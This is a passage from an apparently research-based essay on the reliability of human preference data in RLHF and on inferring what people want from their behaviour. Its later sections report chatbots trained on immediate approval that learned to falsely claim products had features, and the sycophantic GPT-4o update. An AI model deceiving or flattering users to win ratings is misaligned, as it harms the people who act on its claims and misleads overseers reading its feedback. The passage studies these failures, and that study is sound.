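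The researchers chose these 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the table's 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are in RLHF ratings overall. They also used their own judgment to decide whether anyone could plausibly have a preference, and they attributed all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges to non-attitudes. But an annotator might give a greeting 50 one time because it is nothing special and 100 another time because nothing is wrong with it. She would then be using the scale inconsistently, which clearer instructions might fix.

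### When the less consistent annotators leave

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators change which requests count as harmful. They simulated panels of five people and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Leaving out the less consistent annotators changed the result for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average.

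For this result, the researchers measured consistency within themes, such as privacy, rather than with repeated questions. They compared the spread of a person's ratings on each theme with the spread of a random selection of the same person's ratings. Someone who gives one privacy request a 10 and another a 90 can therefore count as inconsistent, even if the second request is much worse. In the appendix, 17 verdicts flipped when panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half, so part of the effect probably comes from changing who is on the panel.

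The result is a better reason to be cautious about filtering annotators than to worry about their contradictions. A developer who removes the less consistent annotators to reduce noise would also end up with a stricter standard of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

### The same two replies, three days later

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is a cleaner test because people judged the same pairs of replies twice. Participants compared two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to notes about the participant and one without. In the retest, with their earlier choices hidden, they favoured the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

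The formula for repeated choices gives 68% agreement if people pick their favourite 80% of the time. The 80% is only a rough estimate. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68% is about ten points either way, and probably more because only ten people made the comparisons. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a failure to agree.

The 68% agreement rate combines 73.9% on strong preferences with 58.6% on slight ones. With so few comparisons, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in six. The researchers nevertheless left out slight preferences because of their low consistency and built their reward model on 291 strong ones, which excluded more than half of the 673 usable judgments that favoured one reply.

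Yet slight preferences carry information. Agreement of 58.6% is consistent with an annotator who picks her favourite about 71% of the time, much like the 70:30 preference for the detailed lease explanation. A reward model can learn from such choices if it has enough examples. Leaving out slight preferences makes the remaining data cleaner, but the model's 72.8% accuracy then applies only to choices people felt strongly about.

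The paper describes that accuracy as approaching people's 73.9% agreement with themselves, which makes the model sound nearly perfect even though higher accuracy may be possible. Someone who agrees with herself 73.9% of the time may pick her favourite 85% of the time, and a model that always predicted her favourite would then be right just as often. Self-agreement is the limit only if people are certain about some pairs and choose at random on all the others. The study of research reports treats the experts' 71.4% agreement with one another as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels, but by the same reasoning the limit could be as high as 83%.

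People can be more consistent when they aren't judging what they like. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two replies were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again much later, in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. That is a lenient test, though, because moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" would also be a one-point change.

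### Counting moods as voters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. It could be her income, the instructions she received, or the day of the week. An annotator who wants detail in the morning and brevity in the afternoon looks inconsistent to a developer who doesn't record the time.

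A reward model trained in the standard way provably ranks replies by Borda count, given unlimited data in which every pair of replies is equally common. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another reply. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower. When one person's preferences depend on her mood, the reward model in effect counts each mood as a separate voter.

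Votes don't show how much is at stake for each voter. In an example from the paper, a company trains an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose reading about it leaves 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 10 units each. The average user gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, yet 80% of the labels go against mentioning the grant. The same arithmetic applies to one annotator who finds a safety warning slightly tedious on four days out of five and badly needs it on the fifth.

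With three or more options, the winner can be one that few people love. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
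| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average value. But if each group chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, medium wins 50.3% of comparisons against short and the same share against long, so it has the highest Borda count. If the three groups were three equally common moods of one reader, she would get medium summaries even though they suit her best in only one mood.

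The ranking can also depend on which replies the developer includes. In another of their examples, a third reply appears as an alternative 2% of the time. Raising that to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every reply, then under mild conditions the reward model still ranks the replies by their average value. So an annotator who makes more mistakes about everything when she is tired does little harm if there is enough data. Tiredness is a bigger problem if it changes what she wants, because no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone.

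### What noise-aware models can't separate

Defenders of standard training can argue that better models of noise will handle contradictions, which is reasonable for purely random ones. If annotators have no view on how an assistant should greet people, their labels will split about evenly and the score gap will correctly be close to zero. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some contradictions favor one side, and that a missing preference should be treated differently from a badly worded question. The figures for β support their first point, since training magnifies an imbalance in the labels but does not change an even split.

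Random noise can also be harmful. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that noisy preferences in simulated robot tasks could worsen a reward model's tendency to learn the wrong goal. Such a model can still do well on comparisons it hasn't seen before.

One remedy is to learn a range of scores for each reply instead of just one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which annotators had picked the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. In the combined data, the content of the replies explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness comparisons alone and 77% for the harmlessness comparisons alone. The lower percentage was a correct sign that something was missing from the combined data.

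They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data rated the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A version that scored each reply by the low end of its range did so 13% of the time. But the width of a range doesn't show whether it came from two sets of instructions, two groups of people or one person's moods.

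Another approach gives each annotator a reliability score, k, and sets the probability of choosing A to 1 / (1 + e^(−kd)). An annotator with a high k nearly always picks the higher-scoring reply, and one with a k of zero picks at random. This works well if everyone wants the same thing and some people are more careful than others. In the lease example, though, A has the higher score, so the model can fit the three people who always pick B only by giving them a negative k. Liu and colleagues, who estimate reliability from annotators' characteristics, describe a negative value as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. A model with a single set of scores can therefore rate people as incompetent when they only have a minority taste.

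Khorasani and colleagues let the amount of noise in people's judgments vary by prompt. In their tests, a separate reward model scored the resulting assistant's replies higher than those of a standard one about two-thirds of the time. The winning version also used ratings of preference strength and corrected for reply length, so this result doesn't establish that it measured the noise correctly.

*PEBS* (2026) estimates how each annotator uses a numerical rating scale, because pooled ratings describe an average rater who may not resemble anyone. This helps when one person's 60 means the same as another's 80. But if one annotator gives consistently higher scores, we can't tell from the scores alone whether she rates generously or likes the replies more.

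A second answer would show more directly what all these methods have to infer from single answers. Shirali and colleagues found that even one extra label from the same person, on a different comparison, allows a partial correction for differences between people. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

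They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator and suggest excluding or reviewing people whose consistency is too low. Across a large group, that many repeats per person would give a good estimate of how much the group wavers, but it is too few to judge individuals. With 20 repeats, an annotator who truly agrees with herself 68% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 85%. A developer who dropped everyone below 60% would lose some annotators who were no less consistent than those who stayed.

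## Can an assistant work out what a person prefers from what they do?

Asking an annotator the same question repeatedly shows how consistent she is, but not whether she picks what she wants. A man who scrolls on his phone every night is consistent, even if he would rather stop. What people do depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it. An assistant sees only what they do, so it can't infer what they want without assuming something about how they choose.

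The theory of revealed preference assumes that people always choose what they prefer, while random utility models assume that any mistakes they make are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without some assumption like these, an assistant could learn nothing about a person's preferences from what they do.

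They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. Suppose the Spanish learner watches a funny video on Monday instead of taking her lesson. At least three combinations fit:

| Value of the video | Value of the lesson | How she chooses |
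|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She takes whatever is worth most to her |
| 0 | 1 | She takes whatever is worth least to her |
| 0 | 0 | She takes the video regardless of its value |

The learner is rational in the top row and anti-rational in the middle one, where she reliably does the opposite of what she wants. Nothing she does can rule out the second possibility, though nobody would believe it of a real person. If we reverse both the values and the planner in any explanation of her behaviour, the predictions stay the same. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes that the assistant knows what she would do in every situation. Her choices therefore leave even the direction of a preference uncertain, and not just its size, as in a random utility model.

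The assistant also can't guarantee a small loss by choosing cautiously. Suppose the lesson and the video each have a value to her between −1 and 1. If the assistant always offers the video, she could lose 2, the largest possible loss, because the lesson might be worth 1 and the video −1. If it tosses a coin, her average loss could still be 1. No policy can guarantee a smaller average loss, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that this limit, half the largest possible loss, applies in general.

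### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the values and the planner. The reversed explanation adds little more than two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

Another bad explanation is that the learner wants to do exactly what she does, so that every action she takes is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Any explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does only that. Adding a rule that assigns these values to such a program takes a few more lines, so this explanation is always close to the simplest one available.

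A realistic explanation would probably be longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that specifying such details requires judgments that can't be made from behaviour alone, but they present this part of their argument as a conjecture.

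Their argument about the reversed explanation is less decisive than it looks. In the standard mathematical form of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's odds. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the reversed explanation is about a thousand times less likely than the original. However, the number of bits depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reversed version is shorter. The explanation that whatever people do is what they want is a more realistic danger, because an assistant that learns from clicks can easily end up acting on it.

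People infer what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and think an assistant might need only a few.

### Assuming a particular weakness

One approach is to tell the assistant which mistakes to expect. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for a simulated person who walks around a small grid looking for lunch, with options that include a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. The program allows for false beliefs about which places are open, and for a form of present bias in which a benefit d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. It compares many combinations of tastes, beliefs and values of k, and gives more weight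 to those that make the observed walks likely.

In one test, a person eats donuts on two days out of three and on the other day takes a long route to the cafe that avoids the nearby donut shop. A program that allows only for random error infers that the person prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' program gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe, because the detour makes sense for someone who wants to eat there but expects to give in to temptation on the way.

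One detour can be stronger evidence than two lunches, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a donut lover eats donuts 90% of the time and takes the detour to the cafe by mistake 1% of the time. The probability of two donut lunches and one detour is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081. If a cafe lover gives in to donuts 40% of the time and takes the detour 10% of the time, the probability is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.016. If the two types were equally common to begin with, the person is about twice as likely to be a cafe lover as a donut lover. The phone users who gave up money to keep their time limits provided similar evidence about their preferences.

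Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people what the person on the grid preferred, and 27 of them (54%) said the cafe, which is too close to an even split to offer much support. In another experiment, 120 people who had seen the person go to the cafe twice rated temptation as the best explanation for a later walk that ended at the donut shop. People who hadn't seen those visits more often explained the same kind of walk by false beliefs or a simple preference for one shop.

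The program can infer that the person prefers the cafe because it treats the pull of nearby donuts as a bias. This assumes that the person's long-run preferences should count over their momentary ones, and observing more of their lunch choices could not show that the assumption is correct.

Behaviour can still help choose between assumptions that both treat people as fairly sensible. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), people compare short clips of an agent moving around a grid. Suppose the agent loses one point for each step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away. Under the usual model, people judge each clip by its total points, so the clips tie at −2.

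The clips would also tie if each step earned a point, even though the agent would then do best by never reaching the goal. Under this model, we can't tell from comparisons between clips of equal length whether the agent should finish the task. Knox and colleagues assume instead that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible moves, so they would prefer the clip that heads for the goal. This model predicted real people's comparisons better, although it requires people to recognise good moves.

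An assistant also has to consider far more possibilities than a few places to eat. *MindZero* (2026) presents a method for inferring users' beliefs and goals so that an assistant can help them proactively. It starts from the same kind of probabilistic inference, but notes that the exact calculation can be intractable in real settings, partly because there are infinitely many possible explanations.

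### Choices that must be mistakes

We can sometimes identify a person's mistake because we know enough about what they want. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that, with suitable extra assumptions, choices can reveal both people's preferences and the ways they fail to act on them. Suppose a fair coin has landed tails five times in a row, and a woman chooses a bet that pays $10 if the next toss lands heads over one that pays $11 if it lands tails. If she cares only about the money, she must think that heads is more likely. An assistant should tell her the odds rather than conclude that she likes heads.

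In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), the same economists describe mistakes as actions that people wouldn't take if they could fully assess the consequences. This definition works well for coins, where it is safe to assume that people want more money, but less well for the Spanish learner, because enjoying a video is a good reason to watch it.

People can also identify their own mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), participants said which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many changed the choice to fit the rule. These revisions are better evidence of a mistake than an outsider's opinion, though some participants may have made them just to look consistent.

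### Quick choices and slow ones

Response times might help an assistant judge how strongly a person prefers what they chose. People usually take longer to choose between options they like about equally, so a quick choice can indicate a strong preference. If a reader picks the detailed news briefing in one second on Monday but takes ten seconds to pick it on Tuesday, she probably wanted it more on Monday.

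But a quick choice can also be a thoughtless one. The learner might tap on a video within a second because she loves the series, or because it was at the top of the screen. In a short online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that mistakes were correlated with response times, which suggests that timing carries some information. Timing is still behaviour, however, and an assistant can't interpret it without a theory of how people choose.

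Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, make this point about behavioural data in general. An inversion problem arises when the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, so someone has to use psychology to infer that state from behaviour. They compare this inference to sonar, which can turn the timing of an echo into a distance only because physicists know how sound travels through water.

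One example is an audit of Facebook in the United States and India. The Feed algorithm, which ranks friends' posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, ranked posts from friends of a different race or religion lower, even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. In a survey, however, users valued these posts about as much as posts from friends of their own race or religion. The algorithm that suggests new friends showed no such pattern, and people seem to choose friends more deliberately than they click on posts. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

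Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues conclude that Feed had learned from automatic reactions users wouldn't endorse. That fits the evidence, but people may also be reluctant to admit in a survey that they care less about some friends' posts.

Researchers have suggested comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking on an article takes little thought, while reading it to the end or commenting on it takes more. If people often click on a certain kind of article but rarely finish it, the clicks are probably a poor guide to what they like. A company could also survey a small sample of users about what they regret, then apply the results to similar users. For example, if the survey showed that some kinds of users often regret watching funny videos, an assistant could treat those users' clicks on them as less certain evidence of what they like.

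Comments may be less automatic than clicks, but they can still be biased, and estimating what people would choose with even more thought requires a mathematical model of automatic behaviour. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues knew of no formal techniques that combine psychology and machine learning to build one. They define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. This definition makes considered preferences the target from the start, although they accept that automatic choices are sometimes better than deliberate ones.

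### Stating a preference or showing it

An assistant could ask people what they want. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment compared this with learning from their choices. First, 267 adults in the United States chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions.

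Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would use these to grade the agents. Their bonus could depend on either their own choices or an agent's, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. One Claude Opus 4.5 agent saw only a participant's first 13 choices, and another saw only the instructions. The table shows how often each agent matched the later choices:

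| Type of question | Agent given past choices | Agent given instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, with a clearly better lottery | 99% | 95% |
| Hard | 69% | 66% |
| Designed to reveal inconsistent attitudes to risk | 70% | 66% |
| All questions | 74% | 71% |

With no information about the participant, Claude matched 65% of the later choices. The past choices therefore added nine percentage points, and the instructions six. The two agents differed by less than half a question out of 13.

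Two past choices worked as well as the instructions only if they came from the hard questions or the ones about inconsistency. Two easy questions raised the figure only to 68%, presumably because most people answer them the same way. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to all 13 choices, matched 75% of the later choices, which is not significantly different from Claude's 74%.

Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions based on a participant's choices, an agent that followed them matched 73%. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. But instructions based on someone's choices also reproduce any mistakes in those choices, so the improvement doesn't show that Claude described what people wanted better than they did.

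The agent given past choices did better for 46% of participants and the one given instructions did better for 28%. They tied for the rest. Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that did better, which is not significantly more than half. Although 82% of participants picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, many of those expectations were wrong.

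All these results measure how well an agent predicts later choices. Suppose a man writes "don't gamble on long shots" and then picks a long shot in the second round. The agent that follows his instructions gets that question wrong, while the one that has seen him pick long shots before may get it right. If he regrets the bet, the agent that followed his instructions served him better, despite its lower score. The experiment therefore tests which agent better predicts momentary choices, not which one better serves considered preferences. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when what they say and what they choose differ, for example because of present bias.

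Past choices had the largest advantage over instructions for participants whose choices were inconsistent. Someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair is the same as the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so this switch violates the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The advantage was about one percentage point for participants who made no switches of this general type, and about seven for those who made all four possible switches.

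Ellis and Huang suggest that people who switch more have more complex preferences, which are harder to describe. But some of these people might want to revise their choices if someone pointed out the conflict, as many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did. In that case, the agent given their choices would do better partly because it repeats their mistakes.

The main results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But when an agent had both the choices and the instructions, and these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

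### Telling lasting preferences from situational ones

An assistant that knows a person's preferences still has to work out which ones apply now. Gao and colleagues' dataset, S2Pref, contains 10,000 synthetic users, each with five stable preferences and five that depend on the situation. For example, a user might like adventurous trips with friends but safer ones with family.

The five large models that Gao and colleagues tested scored between 3.7 and 4.2 out of 5 for suitable recommendations when a request made the situation clear. They scored between 2.8 and 3.2 when the request was vague, because they usually guessed instead of asking. All five did worse on both kinds of request when their history included conversations about the user's other situational preferences. Many of the weaker answers to clear requests fit the user's stable preferences but not the situation.

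*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test with 756 histories, each containing eight earlier conversations and a new request. In one history, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, but computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. The user only hints at these preferences by criticising the assistant's replies, and the model being tested has to infer which preference applies to the new request.

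Precision is the share of the model's answer that is correct, and recall is the share of the user's actual preference that the answer covers. The table shows five of the ten models:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Precision with only relevant conversations | Recall with only relevant conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 65% | 70% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 60% | 63% | 81% |
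| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 40% | 64% | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 52% | 57% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 31% | 47% | 60% |

Much of the difficulty lay in finding the right conversations. Kim and colleagues examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% relied on preferences from the wrong context. Writing a suitable reply was easier. When told what the user preferred, seven of the ten models scored above 9 out of 10 for satisfying that preference. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably do better.

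Most of the models did best when the user had changed their mind, which surprised the researchers. In those histories, the conversations that revealed the current preference tended to come last, and the models relied heavily on recent conversations. This would help the writer if she had permanently stopped wanting blunt criticism, but if she wanted praise for only one evening, an assistant that relied on recent conversations in the same way might still praise her chapters the next day.

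Both tests use simulated users. Human annotators checked that the preferences in CUPID were visible in the conversations, and the researchers revised about 9% of the histories. Researchers can score the answers because they gave each simulated user a preference. But a simulated user in CUPID keeps criticising replies until one fully satisfies that preference, and never settles for something she will regret. A perfect score would only show that a model can identify the preferences of people who always act on them.

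## Does training on immediate approval produce help that people later regret?

Unlike the simulated users in CUPID, real people often approve of a reply before they know whether it helped. A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution may thank a chatbot for finding her a cheap one, then discover at home that it doesn't have 8K. By then the developer may have recorded her thanks as a sign of good service.

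### Happy customers with the wrong television

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots on approval of this kind and measured how well the customers did. In each simulated shop, a customer can buy one of three products or leave with nothing. She has one absolute requirement, such as 8K, and wants the cheapest product that meets it. Only the chatbot can see the products' features, so she has to ask. Her decision then gets a utility score that doesn't depend on what she thinks of the chatbot:

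- If she buys nothing, the score is 0.
- If she buys a product that doesn't meet her requirement, the score is −1.
- If she buys a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid.

Suppose two of the televisions have 8K, one at $1,438 and one at $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the other scores 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77. Buying a third television without 8K scores −1, whatever its price.

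The training had three steps:

1. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays a customer who talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy.
2. The same model, still playing the customer, picks the shop with the more satisfactory service. In the immediate version it judges only the conversations. In the hindsight version it first learns whether the product it bought meets the requirement.
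3. A smaller model, Llama-2-7B, learns from 10,000 of these comparisons to be the kind of chatbot that customers prefer.

| Training | Customer satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. On average, customers would have been better off buying nothing. The 0.18 in the second row is modest, but no customer can score above 0 in a shop that has nothing suitable.

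The chatbots had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest 8K model, although the listing didn't state its resolution. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 television that did have 8K. Liang and colleagues found the same conflict between satisfaction and utility when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

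### Why hindsight removes the reward for false hope

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K. If the chatbot admits this, the customer leaves with nothing and scores 0. If it tells her that the cheapest one has 8K, she buys it expecting a score of 1 and gets −1. The false claim therefore earns the chatbot 1 point more than the truth if she rates it at the end of the chat, based on what she expects, but 1 point less if she rates it after plugging in the television, based on what she got.

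The hindsight version simulates the outcome of a purchase, because testing bad recommendations on thousands of real buyers would be expensive and would harm them. The simulated outcome depends on the product and not on the chatbot's description of it, so even an inaccurate simulation need not reward the chatbot for raising false hopes. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes with the chatbot's own small model. But the chatbot could still learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, for example by recommending a brand that the simulator always overrates.

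Waiting longer before asking also helps, because more of the consequences have arrived. Liang and colleagues prove that the maximum effect of later consequences on a comparison shrinks exponentially with the waiting time. If a person's benefit each day is between 0 and 1 and she discounts it by 10% a day, whatever happens after day N can change the comparison by at most 0.9^(N+1) / 0.1, which is 1.1 after 20 days and 0.05 after 50.

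However, a customer may not regret a purchase if she never learns that there was a better option. In one failure that the researchers report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 one had them. She bought it and scored 770 / 950, or 0.81. The simulated outcome showed her that the racks were adjustable, but not that the cheaper machine had them too. Revealing every product's features would deal with this, but shoppers rarely get that much information.

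### 200 shoppers and their refunds

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B. Each person received a requirement for a product, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

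| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, even though it led to far fewer returns.

The human results also make it less worrying that a language model did all the judging in training. In a separate check, the model picked the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in twenty.

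This is good evidence that training on immediate approval can cause regret, but it doesn't show how often commercial assistants cause it. The purchases were imaginary and the whole session took about five minutes. The chatbots were also small and were rewarded only for the customer's satisfaction, whereas companies usually combine ratings with other signals, such as whether an answer is correct.

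### What Claude's users rated highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for something similar in real use, using other Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The models flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that colleagues are spying on him, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write a breakup message that the user sends word for word.

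Serious cases were rare. These are the approximate rates in Anthropic's summary of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates were much higher in personal conversations. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users mostly asked for this sort of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and seldom pushed back on the answer.

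The researchers also ran the classifiers on a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or sent the messages it had drafted. Some of these users wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

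People who had adopted false beliefs were the exception, giving more thumbs-ups than average even when they seemed to have acted on those beliefs. In the main sample, most of those who seemed to have acted on them still expressed belief rather than regret. Like the woman with the dishwasher, they hadn't found out that anything was wrong.

The fall in ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifiers often relied on expressions of regret to identify people who had acted on Claude's advice, and people who say they regret something will naturally rate it badly. We therefore can't use the sample to estimate what share of everyone who sends a message drafted by Claude regrets it. People have little reason to come back and report that a message went well, and they may not come back if it ended their relationship. The classifiers found signs that a user had acted against their own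 values in only 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, which Sharma and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

The above-average ratings don't have this problem, but they come only from people who chose to press a button. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who want comfort may just give higher ratings. The pattern held in every subject area, so topic is less likely to explain it.

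The classifiers are fairly reliable for a broad picture. Claude Opus 4.5's severity ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases. But the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a "mild" rating as a success even when a person rated the conversation "moderate". That difference would exclude the conversation from the analysis of thumbs-ups.

High ratings also don't automatically shape the finished assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the reward model scored highest did little to change the share that took over the user's judgment. The extra criteria seem to have removed most of the incentive that training on thumbs-ups alone would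 create, without adding an incentive to resist such requests.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that gave users' approval more influence on GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

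OpenAI believes that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the company also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model based on the users' response and later called this "the wrong call".

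OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days after the release, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. That fits the shopping experiment, but the update changed several things at once, including how ChatGPT used memory and recent data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the clicks. The company also didn't report whether people regretted following the model's advice. User feedback also helped correct the problem, since it was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days.

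### Flattering advice about a quarrel

Experiments can separate people's taste for flattery from other differences between conversations. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two such experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model. People rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became less willing to repair their relationship with the other person in the conflict.

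This confirms that immediate ratings reward flattery, at least in advice about quarrels. It is less clear that people regret the result. A woman who doesn't apologise to her sister may be glad a month later that she stood her ground, or she may lose touch with her and never learn that an apology would have worked. The experiments measured what people intended to do after the conversation, so they can't distinguish these outcomes.

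Longer trials provide little evidence that approval is a good measure of benefit, but they don't show much harm either. *Who's in Charge?* mentions two randomised trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that found no clear long-term benefit to well-being. In the Luettgau trial, people readily followed personal advice from AI.

### Alignment myopia

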